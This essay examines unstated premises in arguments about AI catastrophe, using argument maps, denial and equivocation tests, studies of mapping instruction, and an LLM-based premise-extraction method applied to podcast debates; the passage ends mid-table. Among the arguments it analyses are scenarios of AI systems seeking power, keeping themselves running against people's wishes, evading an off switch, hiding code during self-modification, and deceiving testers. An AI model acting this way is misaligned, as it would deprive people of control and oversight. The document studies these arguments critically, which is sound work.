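# Finding unstated premises in arguments about AI catastrophe

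## What an unstated premise is and how to find the one an argument needs

An unstated premise is a claim that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow but that its author does not state. Philosophers have discussed such premises since Aristotle, and teachers of critical thinking, test designers and computational linguists have developed ways to find them. Public arguments on both sides of whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe are often short, so they leave a lot unstated.

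One argument about AI catastrophe is "AI systems will be smarter than us, so we will lose control of them." *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The claim before "so" is the premise, the reason given for believing the conclusion, which is the claim after "so".

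An argument is valid when its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The one-liner is not valid. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, describes a quick way to show that an argument is invalid, which is to keep its form, change its subject, and look for a case with a true premise and a false conclusion. He applies this to the argument that nuclear weapons prevented a war between the superpowers because there has been no such war since both sides got them. An argument of the same form would conclude that new cars kept the peace between two neighbours because they have not fought since they bought them. A parallel to the AI argument is "The government's scientific advisers are smarter than its ministers, so the ministers will lose control of them." The premise may well be true, but the conclusion is false,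 since ministers still dismiss advisers. If AI is different, the reason must be something other than its being smarter, and the one-liner leaves that reason out.

Logicians call an argument an enthymeme if it leaves at least one premise, or its conclusion, unstated. Most real arguments are enthymemes. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports on two samples of real arguments, in which the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of those from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from callers to radio talk shows. A gap in an argument about AI is therefore no evidence against its conclusion, but it matters whether a true premise can fill the gap.

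### The repairs on offer

The quickest repair is to add the premise "if AI systems are smarter than us, we will lose control of them". This makes the argument valid but doesn't explain why the conclusion follows. Such a premise, called the argument's "associated conditional", can be added to any argument. Hitchcock's 1985 paper points out that it would make even "two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia" valid. Anyone who doubted the step from "smarter" to "out of control" will doubt the conditional for the same reasons. Adding it also invites a regress, which Lewis Carroll set out in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If every inference needs a premise to license it, the enlarged argument needs another, and so on without end. Govier concludes in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that critics should exclude the associated conditional from the list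 of candidates.

More informative repairs exist, for example:

- Whatever is smarter than its controllers escapes their control.
- Whatever is smarter than its controllers usually escapes their control.
- AI systems will have aims that conflict with ours, will seek power to pursue them, and will be smart enough to get it.
- People will hand more and more decisions to smarter systems and will be unable to take them back.

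The universal claim makes the argument valid, but the ministers are counterexamples to it. Adding "usually" may make the claim consistent with them, but the conclusion is then only probable. The delegation premise involves no hostile aims.

Most of the literature discusses the premise about conflicting aims, which brings in two terms, misalignment and power-seeking. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. One reason to expect it, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), is that it is hard to specify precisely what we want an AI to do. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction as a means to other aims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out a much longer argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which power-seeking by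 misaligned systems ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The one-line argument concludes only that we would lose control, so it needs a further premise to reach catastrophe.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote I. J. Good's early case for a fast takeoff. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Speed matters to the one-liner because a slow takeoff would leave people time to notice and fix failures of control.

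### Choosing a repair

Which premise to add depends on what the critic wants to know. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, borrows a distinction between used and needed assumptions from Robert Ennis, a theorist of critical thinking. A used assumption is a reason the speaker actually relied on, consciously or not. A needed assumption is one the argument requires to be good, no matter who offers it. Ennis treats a claim about what a speaker relied on as a hypothesis, to be judged by how well it explains her words given what we know about her. If the one-liner comes from someone who has written for years about misaligned goals, the used premise is probably the one about conflicting aims. If it comes from someone worried about banks that leave lending to software, the used premise is probably the one about delegation.

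Many assumptions are not missing premises in either sense. Burke imagines someone who concludes that a wine is not Port because Port would have tasted sweet. The assumption that Port is generally sweet supports the stated premise, while the assumption that this wine is dry connects that premise to the conclusion. In the AI case, "progress will not stall" supports the stated premise "AI systems will be smarter than us". A critic who attacks it is disputing that premise, not the inference drawn from it.

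Under the principle of charity, a critic prefers a reasonable reading of an argument to a foolish one. Plumer, in *Necessary Assumptions*, adopts a moderate version from Govier, in which the critic presumes that people who appear to be arguing are trying to give good reasons, until something shows otherwise. Govier is much more wary of strong charity, now often called steelmanning, in which the critic substitutes the best available argument for the conclusion. That reconstruction may be clear and elegant but a different argument from the one given. Reading the AI one-liner as "smarter always wins" is too uncharitable, while replacing it with Carlsmith's argument and crediting the speaker is too charitable. The same care applies to sceptical one-liners. "People build AI systems, so people can switch them off" needs the premise that builders will keep the ability to switch these systems off,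 even after copies have spread and businesses have come to depend on them. It doesn't need the implausible premise that no inventor has ever lost control of an invention.

Burke noticed that a charitable critic, who always picks the most plausible repair, will always end up with the associated conditional, which is useless. Every premise that makes the argument valid entails that conditional, so none can be more plausible than it is. He proposes that critics name an unstated premise only when they accept it themselves, to show why the inference is good. If they find no acceptable premise, they should attack the inference directly and attribute no premise to anyone. This helps in a heated dispute because it stops people from inventing a premise in order to refute it. But two sides often find out where they differ only when somebody writes the contested premise down, so it seems better to write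 it down and label it a candidate.

### Warrants and schemes

Some philosophers deny that the missing link is a premise. Stephen Toulmin proposed in 1958 that a warrant joins the reasons to the conclusion. A warrant is a licence to move from one kind of claim to another, and it may have exceptions and may need backing of its own. Hitchcock's later paper defends the same view, partly from introspection. People who reason silently have no sense of having left a premise out, and since they are their own audience, they can hardly have omitted it because the audience already knows it. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, likewise holds that an unstated general premise supports something already implicit in the argument, the claim that the conclusion follows. For someone checking an argument about AI, the label matters little, because the link has to be right either way. But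 thinking of it as a licence makes it natural to ask when it doesn't apply.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, made that question systematic. His argument schemes are common patterns of everyday reasoning with slots for the premises, and each comes with critical questions for checking the ways the pattern can fail. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, applied the schemes to 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. One tweet cites a person named Birx as saying that a vaccine's power to prevent infection was never proven. It fits the scheme called argument from position to know, in which someone is in a position to know about a subject and asserts something about it, so it is true. The tweet's unstated premise is that Birx was in a position to know about vaccines. "Leading AI researchers say AI could cause human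 extinction, so it could" fits the same scheme. Its critical questions are whether the researchers are in a position to know about extinction as well as about AI, whether they are honest, and whether they really said it. The same scheme and questions apply to "the engineers who build these systems say they are harmless".

Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators reached an agreement score of 0.516 on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. During training, agreement among three annotators rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds. Some of the gain came when they had to write out the premises and name a scheme, and a sharper rise came when the guidelines narrowed the range of content that counted. In a fourth round the score fell to 0.310, and the researchers found on review that one annotator's work had been uneven throughout. Writing out premises and naming a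 scheme probably helps people agree, though the study can't separate that effect from the effect of training. Even with preparation and shared instructions, annotators often disagreed about whether anything was missing, before they got to what it was.

### Must the repaired argument be watertight?

Deductivists hold that all good arguments are valid, so they think a critic should add premises until the conclusion follows with certainty. Govier quotes a textbook by Stephen Thomas that recommends this because it moves all the doubt from the inferences to the premises, where a reader can inspect it. This makes the method attractive for analyzing a public controversy.

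Govier objects to treating every argument as a valid deduction with unstated premises. On that view, there are no bad inferences, and ordinary arguments from experience or analogy become incomplete deductions. She also objects that an argument can be completed in endless ways, so finding a false premise in one completion doesn't refute the others. The method is cumbersome in practice. When she tries it on a two-step argument about Voltaire's attempts to weigh fire, she adds five premises and is still not sure she has finished.

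Alternatively, a premise can make the conclusion only likely. A logic page from Lander University gives a seventeenth-century example from Henry Aldrich: most men who envy also hate; this man envies; so this man probably hates. Changing "most" to "all" would make the argument valid, but the premise would then be false.

The AI one-liner faces the same choice, and a debate over it can go wrong when the critic refutes the claim that smarter things always escape control, while the defender meant only that there is a serious chance they will. Pastor and Oostdijk suggest a workable compromise. They require validity only as a check that no step remains hidden, and use the scheme and the text to determine which premise is faithful. If the conclusion is uncertain, its wording can include the uncertainty. "There is a substantial chance that we will lose control" follows validly from premises that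 are themselves about chances, so the defender doesn't have to claim that smarter things always escape control.

### Two tests

Plumer, who worked for the body that sets the American Law School Admission Test, offers a criterion that amounts to a denial test. If the inference still works when we suppose a candidate premise is false and keep everything else, the argument does not need that premise. One test question argues that a railroad which combines freight and commuter service serves neither group well, so a successful railroad must concentrate on one. The conclusion no longer follows if a railroad can succeed without serving its customers well, so the argument needs the premise that it cannot. But the conclusion still follows if concentrating on commuters does not guarantee success, because the argument claims only that concentration is necessary.

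We can test the one-line AI argument by denying possible premises in turn. If AI systems will not be conscious, they could still be just as hard to control, so the argument does not need consciousness. If some method of control would work against smarter systems, the inference is weaker but could still hold, since people might neglect to use that method. The argument therefore needs only the weaker claim that the methods will fail or people will fail to use them. If the systems' goals are exactly what their developers intended, people could still lose control by delegating too much. So the conclusion that we will lose control does not require misalignment, but the conclusion that we will lose control and it will be a catastrophe can hardly be reached without misalignment or some substitute for it.

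The test also works on arguments from evidence to a cause, where the needed premise often rules out a rival explanation. Suppose certain brain areas are smaller in the schizophrenic member of a pair of identical twins. This shows that brain damage causes schizophrenia only if neither the illness nor the drugs used to treat it shrank those areas. Plumer adds that the argument does not need to rule out far-fetched explanations, such as visitors from space with a ray gun. Similarly, "the model deceived its testers, so it has hidden aims" needs the premise that the model was not just playing a role it learned from its training text.

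Ennis, writing with Stephen Norris, rejected the idea of necessary assumptions, arguing that a narrower premise will always do. "Mike is a dog, so Mike is an animal" could rest on "all dogs are animals" or on "all dogs whose names begin with M are animals". Plumer replies that nothing in the argument makes the letter M relevant, and that similar cases must be treated alike. On his view, someone who says that AI will escape control because it is smarter, and gives no other reason, has to account for the example of the ministers and their advisers. Burke says, more gently, that the example refutes the broad premise and leaves a narrower one about AI without visible support. Calling the narrower premise unsupported seems fairer, because the defender may well have a reason to treat AI as special, such as its speed or the ease of copying it, but then has to state that reason.

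The equivocation test checks whether a key word keeps the same meaning throughout an argument. Müller and Cannon apply it to a two-premise argument for existential risk. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means the general ability humans have, but more of it, while in the second it means skill at reaching whatever goals one has. If both premises use the general sense, the second becomes doubtful, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. If both use the narrow sense, it becomes doubtful that the system would escape human control, because a program can beat everyone at chess without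 any information about the world beyond the board.

Häggström answers that skill at reaching goals is enough for both premises. A system whose goal is to make paperclips, if asked to consider caring about ecosystems instead, would judge the switch by how many paperclips it yields, and would normally decline. He grants that moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals, leaves part of the question open. This leaves the argument weaker but not defeated. Because it concludes only that there is a risk, it needs only the premise, which nobody had stated, that a superintelligent system able to reflect on its goals might still keep bad ones. People sometimes revise their goals, but that is no assurance that such systems would.

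A single word can also shift in meaning during an argument. *Orthogonality* usually means the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a switch from the modest claim that a highly intelligent system with alien goals is possible in theory to a stronger one, which makes hostile AI look more likely than the argument has shown. In the one-liner, "control" is ambiguous. It can mean being able to switch off a particular system or being able to steer a society full of such systems, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the other.

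## Argument maps and the evidence that they improve reasoning

The denial test and the equivocation test are easy to use on a one-line argument but harder to use on a page of prose, because the reader first has to work out which claims support which. An argument map is a diagram of that structure, with the conclusion at the top, the reasons below it, and lines connecting each reason or objection to the claim it supports or opposes. The logician Richard Whately published an early version in the 1820s, but maps became popular in teaching only after software made them easy to draw and rearrange.

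### From prose to map

Davies, Barnett and van Gelder demonstrate the method in *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning* with a typical letter to a newspaper. The letter writer argues that dogs fetch balls and cats don't, so you can play with dogs but not with cats, and dogs are therefore clearly better pets.

The mapper starts by numbering the claims. A claim is a single complete sentence that someone could accept or deny, so the mapper leaves out questions, exclamations and filler such as "clearly". The mapper then works out what the writer is trying to prove and puts that at the top. Here it is the last claim, that dogs make better pets. The two claims about playing make one point, so they share a box. The word "so" shows that the claim about fetching supports the conclusion only indirectly, by supporting the claim about playing. The finished map has three levels, with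 the most general claim at the top and the most specific at the bottom.

No box on an argument map may contain reasoning. Davies and colleagues give the example that the poor are more powerful than the rich in a democracy because there are more of them. This argument contains two claims, so it takes two boxes, and the line between them replaces "because". Under the rules in Reasoning Lab's *Argument Maps the Rules* (2013), students ask how we know each claim is true and put the answer in a box below it. They can stop when they reach a source that their audience accepts without further argument. For the claim that there is no milk in the fridge, Davies and colleagues say a housemate's word will probably do.

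Next, the mapper decides which premises are co-premises, which support the conclusion only together. The test is to suppose that one of them is false and see whether the others still give any support. Suppose someone says that we should go to Rome because it is beautiful, and also because we need to visit your relatives and could do so there. Rome's beauty is a separate reason. The other two claims are co-premises, because the need to visit your relatives is a reason to go to Rome only if we can visit them from there. Refuting one co-premise defeats the whole reason it belongs to, but leaves any separate reasons intact. Davies and colleagues find that students who read arguments in prose often just count the mistakes and decide that the side with more of them must be wrong. Someone who has heard five bad arguments for AI catastrophe could easily do the same and overlook a sixth that is good.

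The mapper attaches each objection to the specific claim it attacks. "Rome is expensive" is an objection to going, while "your relatives are away in August" is an objection only to the reason about relatives. A critic can also accept every premise but deny that together they support the conclusion. The mapper attaches that objection to the line connecting the premises to the conclusion, but once the missing premise is written out, the critic will usually find that the objection applies to that premise.

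### Two checks for missing premises

Students learn two checks for finding unstated premises. Both start from the Golden Rule in Reasoning Lab's *Tutorial 2*, that every simple argument has at least two co-premises. The Rabbit Rule requires every significant term in the conclusion to appear in a premise, just as a rabbit can't be pulled out of a hat unless it was already there. The Holding Hands Rule requires every term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion to appear in another premise. A term that occurs only once is called a "dangler" and shows where the argument has a gap.

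Davies and colleagues apply the checks to an argument about Jackson Pollock's abstract painting *Blue Poles*. The argument is that only art that represents the world can appeal to a broad audience for generations to come, so *Blue Poles* will not appeal to a broad audience. The painting's name is in the conclusion but not in the premise, which breaks the Rabbit Rule. "Represents the world" appears only in the premise, which breaks the Holding Hands Rule. Adding the premise that *Blue Poles* does not represent the world fixes both faults. A strict user of the rules would also notice that "for generations to come" is missing from the conclusion. The argument shows at most that the painting won't keep a broad audience for generations, and the painting could still have one today.

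Because the checks compare words, a bad argument can pass them. "All dogs are animals, all cats are animals, so all dogs are cats" has no danglers. The uninformative associated conditional also passes, since it repeats every term on both sides. A word that changes its meaning between premises still counts as the same word. Reasoning Lab warns that the rules don't determine the missing premise mechanically or guarantee that an argument is good. The rules are good at showing which terms the missing premise has to connect.

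### An argument that AI will disempower people

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues outline the usual argument that people could lose control of AI. In short, the premises are that it is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do, that a system will have reason to gather resources and keep itself running whatever its goal, and that AI systems will become far more intelligent than people. The conclusion is that AI systems will disempower people.

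"Disempower" appears only in the conclusion, so the Rabbit Rule calls for a premise that contains it. "Hard to specify" and "have reason to" each appear in only one premise, so the Holding Hands Rule calls for partners. Filling the gaps gives this map, with the unstated claims in square brackets:

- C: AI systems will disempower people.
  - P1: [AI systems will gather resources and keep themselves running against people's wishes.]
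    - P1a: It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do.
    - P1b: [If that is hard to specify, AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's wishes.]
    - P1c: Whatever its goal, an AI system will have reason to gather resources and keep itself running.
    - P1d: [AI systems whose goals conflict with people's wishes will act on that reason, even against those wishes.]
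  - P2: AI systems will become far more intelligent than people.
  - P3: [Systems that gather resources and keep themselves running against people's wishes, and are far more intelligent than people, will disempower them.]

P1, P2 and P3 are co-premises, and so are P1a to P1d. Half of the eight claims were missing from the prose. P1b is easy to overlook, and it isn't obviously true, because an imperfect specification might still produce goals close enough to what people want. P1d is also open to doubt, because a system can have a reason to gather resources and a stronger reason not to, for instance if it learned in training to defer to people.

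The map also helps to sort objections by premise. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". This bears on P2, but refutes it only if people will take the advice. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off, which is an objection to P3. Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply it with energy and chips, and so would want to preserve humanity. This is a stronger argument against the risk of extinction than against the risk of disempowerment, since a system could keep people alive and working without letting them decide anything. It counts against P3 only with the added claim that people could use this dependence as leverage.

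Swoboda and colleagues combine these objections into the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". In this argument, a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people could intervene at each one, so people are able to prevent the catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints are weak, because a superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade far better than people and could probably get around an off switch. That reply depends on a strong reading of P2, so someone who expects AI to be only somewhat smarter than people can't use it. The sceptic's argument also has a gap, because it concludes only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. To conclude that they *will*, the sceptic needs the further premise that people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and agree to act.

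### The Distraction Argument

Some critics say that discussing existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased outputs and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "Distraction Argument" with two premises. The first is that discussing existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing present harms. The conclusion is that discussing existential risk distracts from addressing present harms.

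This is valid, but the second premise is just the associated conditional, so the actual connection is still hidden. The first premise breaks the rule against putting several claims in one box. The wording also makes the four effects co-premises, so that refuting any one would sink the argument. A critic who uses the argument would surely say that each effect is a separate reason. Each then needs three boxes: the thing is happening, the discussion of existential risk causes it, and it distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask those three questions of each effect when they evaluate the argument, and their answers are roughly these:

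| Supposed effect | Is it happening? | Does the discussion cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly; academics and civil society groups speak too | More likely their existing power and resources | It could |
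| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

The last column depends on the unstated premise that attention and money are zero-sum, so any spent on future risks are taken from work on present harms. Applying the Rabbit Rule would have revealed this gap if the conditional had not hidden it, because none of the four effects mentions addressing present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, though they grant that there may be some trade-offs, and they judge the argument largely unsupported.

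Their case against the distraction argument also has a gap. They point out that interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady while talk of existential risk increased. This evidence weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if existential risk hadn't competed for attention.

The Distraction Argument also doesn't address whether the existential risk is real. To conclude that people should stop discussing the risk, one needs the premise that the distraction does more harm than the warnings do good, which depends on how large the risk is. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a view on its size in a 2024 interview, when she called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" as well as complaining about the distraction. The argument then depends heavily on her view that the risk is very unlikely,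 which needs its own argument.

Argument maps help less with vague terms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a third argument, the "Argument from Human Frailty", whose premise is that AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and poor foresight. The conclusion is that we need not spend much on studying AI takeover, because we have reason to reduce those failings anyway. The full reconstruction has no danglers. But if "frailty" covers every decision that contributes to a disaster, the premise is trivially true, and reducing the relevant frailties may require the research on takeover that the argument was meant to show is unnecessary.

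### Does training in mapping raise test scores?

These maps take time to make, so it matters whether they improve reasoning. Most of the research concerns students' test scores. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied 105 first-year students who took a 12-week seminar at Princeton University between 2013 and 2017. The students mapped passages from professional philosophy papers in groups of two or three, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and received written comments on each set. A control group of 56 first-year students had no such training.

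Both groups took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and controls answered 0.5 more. The two groups' gains differed by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also scored 15 seminar essays and 44 from a philosophy lecture course. The seminar essays were better by 0.87 standard deviations, but the confidence interval is wide (0.26 to 1.48) because there were so few essays.

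Princeton's enrolment system prevented random assignment, so Cullen and colleagues tried to recruit controls who had wanted to join the seminar but found it full, which makes the groups more alike. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, later reanalysed the data with several methods for comparing students of similar background. They estimated the seminar's effect at 1.38 to 1.66 questions, close to the 1.5 the original analysis gave after adjusting for starting scores. They also calculated that an unmeasured trait could explain the result if it made students only 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar. Students who felt weak at logic, for example, may have been keener to enrol and had more to gain.

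A larger problem is that the control group had no training in argument analysis. The study is good evidence that an intensive course in analysing arguments works, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the diagrams.

Studies from other universities don't resolve this. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations across 26 studies, many unpublished, of one-semester mapping courses. The average was 0.85 in the 15 courses with the most mapping practice. These figures compare students before and after a course. Students gain about 0.11 in a semester of college anyway, so he estimated the benefit over ordinary college at about 0.6, or 0.7 for the intensive courses.

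Other teaching of critical thinking has smaller effects on average. TUM Clearinghouse's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* summarises a 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, which found a mean effect of 0.30 across 341 studies. But teaching that combined dialogue, applied problems and mentoring reached 0.57, and a good mapping course offers all of these. Abrami's team also screened out weaker study designs, while van Gelder's average comes from before-and-after comparisons. So good teaching may explain most of the larger average effect of his method.

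The size of the measured gain also depends on the test. Most earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues criticise as unreliable. They report that when students in other recent studies took both this test and LSAT questions, the effects were a third as large on the LSAT questions. If that ratio held in general, an average gain of 0.7 would shrink to a little over 0.2.

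Some attempts to reproduce the large gains have failed. Van Gelder, who developed the mapping program Rationale, replied in a 2006 post on his website that these attempts used maps but left out the other part of his method, "lots of argument mapping practice". He predicted that students who practiced little would gain little, and the higher average in the intensive courses fits that prediction. But his reply depends on the premise that too little practice caused the weak results, rather than some other difference, and the post neither names the failed studies nor says how many hours their students practiced. Unless someone fixes the required amount of practice in advance, the reply could excuse any failure. And if practice matters so much, perhaps practice without maps would work nearly as well. Van Gelder thinks maps make each hour of practice more useful. To test that, researchers would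 have to randomly assign students to equally intensive courses with and without maps, and in 2015 he wrote that nobody had run a large trial of this kind.

Research since then has not filled the gap. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument visualization in higher education, found that 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. It called for large randomised trials with standard tests. Its search for studies ended in February 2024, and it did not formally grade the quality of each study.

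### Does reading a map improve understanding?

Far more people could read argument maps than will ever take a course in making them, and researchers can more easily run randomised experiments on readers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran one with 204 American adults in *Graphionale*. Participants answered 15 puzzles, and after each answer they saw an AI model's reasoning and could change their answer. Some saw the reasoning as an argument map and others as organised text with the same content. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning led to a wrong answer.

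On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw maps followed the faulty reasoning 14 percentage points less often and corrected it 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On puzzles about visual patterns, people who saw maps corrected the faulty reasoning 23 points less often. Yet people found maps less satisfying than text on the verbal puzzles and more satisfying on the visual ones.

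Arguments about AI catastrophe are verbal and hard, so the verbal result is encouraging. But with maps, the participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking became better at resisting bad reasoning and also more inclined to reject good reasoning, which is a caution for anyone who audits arguments. The puzzles also tested the search for unstated premises only a little. Wang and colleagues took the study's pattern of errors from 60 samples of faulty reasoning, of which half drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence and only a sixth left out something essential.

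Maps might also help people give a fair hearing to arguments they dislike. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma gave online participants an argument for a wall on the US-Mexico border, either as prose or as a map. Opponents of the wall rated the prose argument less intelligent than supporters did, but prior views did not predict ratings among participants who saw the map. The bias returned when the map was jumbled, with the same claims in the wrong places, so the diagram format alone did not explain the effect.

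This was a pilot study of one argument, and the researchers had planned a replication but not yet done it. Opponents of the wall also came to view it slightly more favourably after seeing the map. They may have understood the argument better, or the map may only have been more persuasive. A map of one side's case can leave out the best objections, just as prose can.

### Does mapping improve forecasts?

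Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question about the future, and none of these studies scored people's predictions. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) comes closest. It describes a system in which people or software agents argue over time about the probability of an event, such as an election result. Someone proposes a forecast, others argue for raising or lowering it, and the system flags forecasts that look irrational given the arguments before combining the rest. The evaluation suggested that this could make forecasts more accurate. But the flagging and combining may have helped as much as the structured arguments, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how drawing a map would affect a forecaster's accuracy.

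The gains on tests also may not carry over to arguments about AI catastrophe. A logical reasoning question has one correct answer, and nearly everything needed to find it is on the page. A forecaster who accepts the map of the disempowerment argument still has to judge how likely P1b and P3 are, and neither rests on a source that both sides accept. Unless the mapper adds probabilities, a near-certainty and a guess look the same on an ordinary map. The map also covers only one route to the conclusion, so refuting P1 would not rule out people handing over power voluntarily.

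A fair test would randomly assign forecasters to map a question or to write about it in prose for the same length of time, and score their forecasts once the answers were known. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction this way, so the test would have to use nearer events, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain benchmark within a year. Applying the result to catastrophe would require another premise, that what helps people forecast near-term events also helps them forecast unprecedented ones.

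## Using language models to extract unstated premises

There is far more public argument about AI than anyone could map by hand. Lex Fridman's podcast alone has nearly 500 episodes, most of them two to three hours long. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read transcripts of all of them and propose premises that the speakers left out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong did this in *Why They Disagree* (2026), using a method called PEEL (Premise Extraction using an Ensemble of LLMs).

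### How PEEL works

The models first summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. Every later step works from these summaries. The models then list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and sort the premises into five types:

- A definitional premise fixes what a term covers.
- A factual premise states that something is or was the case.
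- A forecast states that something will happen.
- A causal premise states that one thing produces, prevents or changes another.
- An evaluative premise states that something is good or bad.

Three operators link the premises. Combination (+) joins premises that work together, like co-premises on an argument map. Implication (⇒) leads from premises to a further claim. Valuation (^) attaches a value judgment to a claim about the world.

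The models also mark each premise as explicit or implicit. They find the implicit ones by inferring what the argument would need to be coherent, on the assumption that the speaker meant it to be. This is a form of the principle of charity.

Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, each do every task independently. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares their answers with the source text and makes the final decision. An ordinary program then checks the form of the result, for instance that every premise connects to the conclusion, and sends faulty output back for repair.

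### Two guests on controlling AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued on the podcast that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. PEEL extracted eight premises, paraphrased here:

- Y1 (factual): A perpetual motion machine is impossible.
- Y2 (definitional): Permanent control of a superintelligence would be a kind of perpetual safety machine.
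- Y3 (forecast): AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter malevolent people.
- Y4 (factual): Existential risks allow no second chance.
- Y5 (causal): Guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more.
- Y6 (factual, unstated): Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
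- Y7 (factual): Mathematical checking of software never gives complete certainty, especially if the software modifies itself.
- Y8 (causal): A self-modifying system can always store some of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last.

In PEEL's notation, the argument is ((Y1 + Y2) + (Y5 + Y6)) + Y3 + Y4 + (Y7 + Y8) ⇒ conclusion.

Y6 passes the denial test, because if some team had kept a huge program free of bugs for a century, the job Y5 describes would be hard but not hopeless. Still, Y6 is not enough, since people often do things that nobody has done before. The argument also needs the premise that software engineering will never improve enough, which PEEL did not list. Getting from "no guarantee" to a likely catastrophe requires a further premise that anything short of a guarantee will eventually fail disastrously.

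Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued on the same podcast that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. PEEL found three separate arguments for his conclusion. The first is that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and the assistants will block it much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The second is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. The third is that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

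PEEL marked all 15 premises in LeCun's full chain as explicit, but his argument also relies on unstated ones. The spam-filter route needs the premise that the assistants will be loyal to their users, since a smart but misaligned assistant would not protect them. The appeal to history needs the premise that countermeasures will arrive before any irreversible damage.

PEEL then compares the two chains and looks for divergences, which are pairs of incompatible claims about the same thing. A divergence is a root if it doesn't depend on any other. PEEL found seven divergences between LeCun and Yampolskiy, with three roots:

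- whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones
- whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to risks that allow no second chance

The first root divergence is doubtful because PEEL treats LeCun's forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually as conflicting with Y3, when both could be true. PEEL derives the four remaining divergences from this one. The other two roots seem real, and both depend on LeCun's missing premise that defences will arrive in time. Here the extracted chains were useful mainly because they made it easy to see what PEEL had missed.

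### What guests leave unstated

Koçak and colleagues collected 1,943 conclusions about AI from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. The typical argument had five premises. PEEL's models found at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. The true share is probably higher, because PEEL does not require the conclusion to follow with certainty and its models missed the gaps in LeCun's argument. Hitchcock, who did require certainty, found gaps in more than nine out of ten arguments.

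The table shows how often guests left each type of premise unstated, and how the types figure in the debate about existential risk.

| Type of premise | Share left unstated (all topics) | Share of premises (existential risk) | Share of root divergences (existential risk) |
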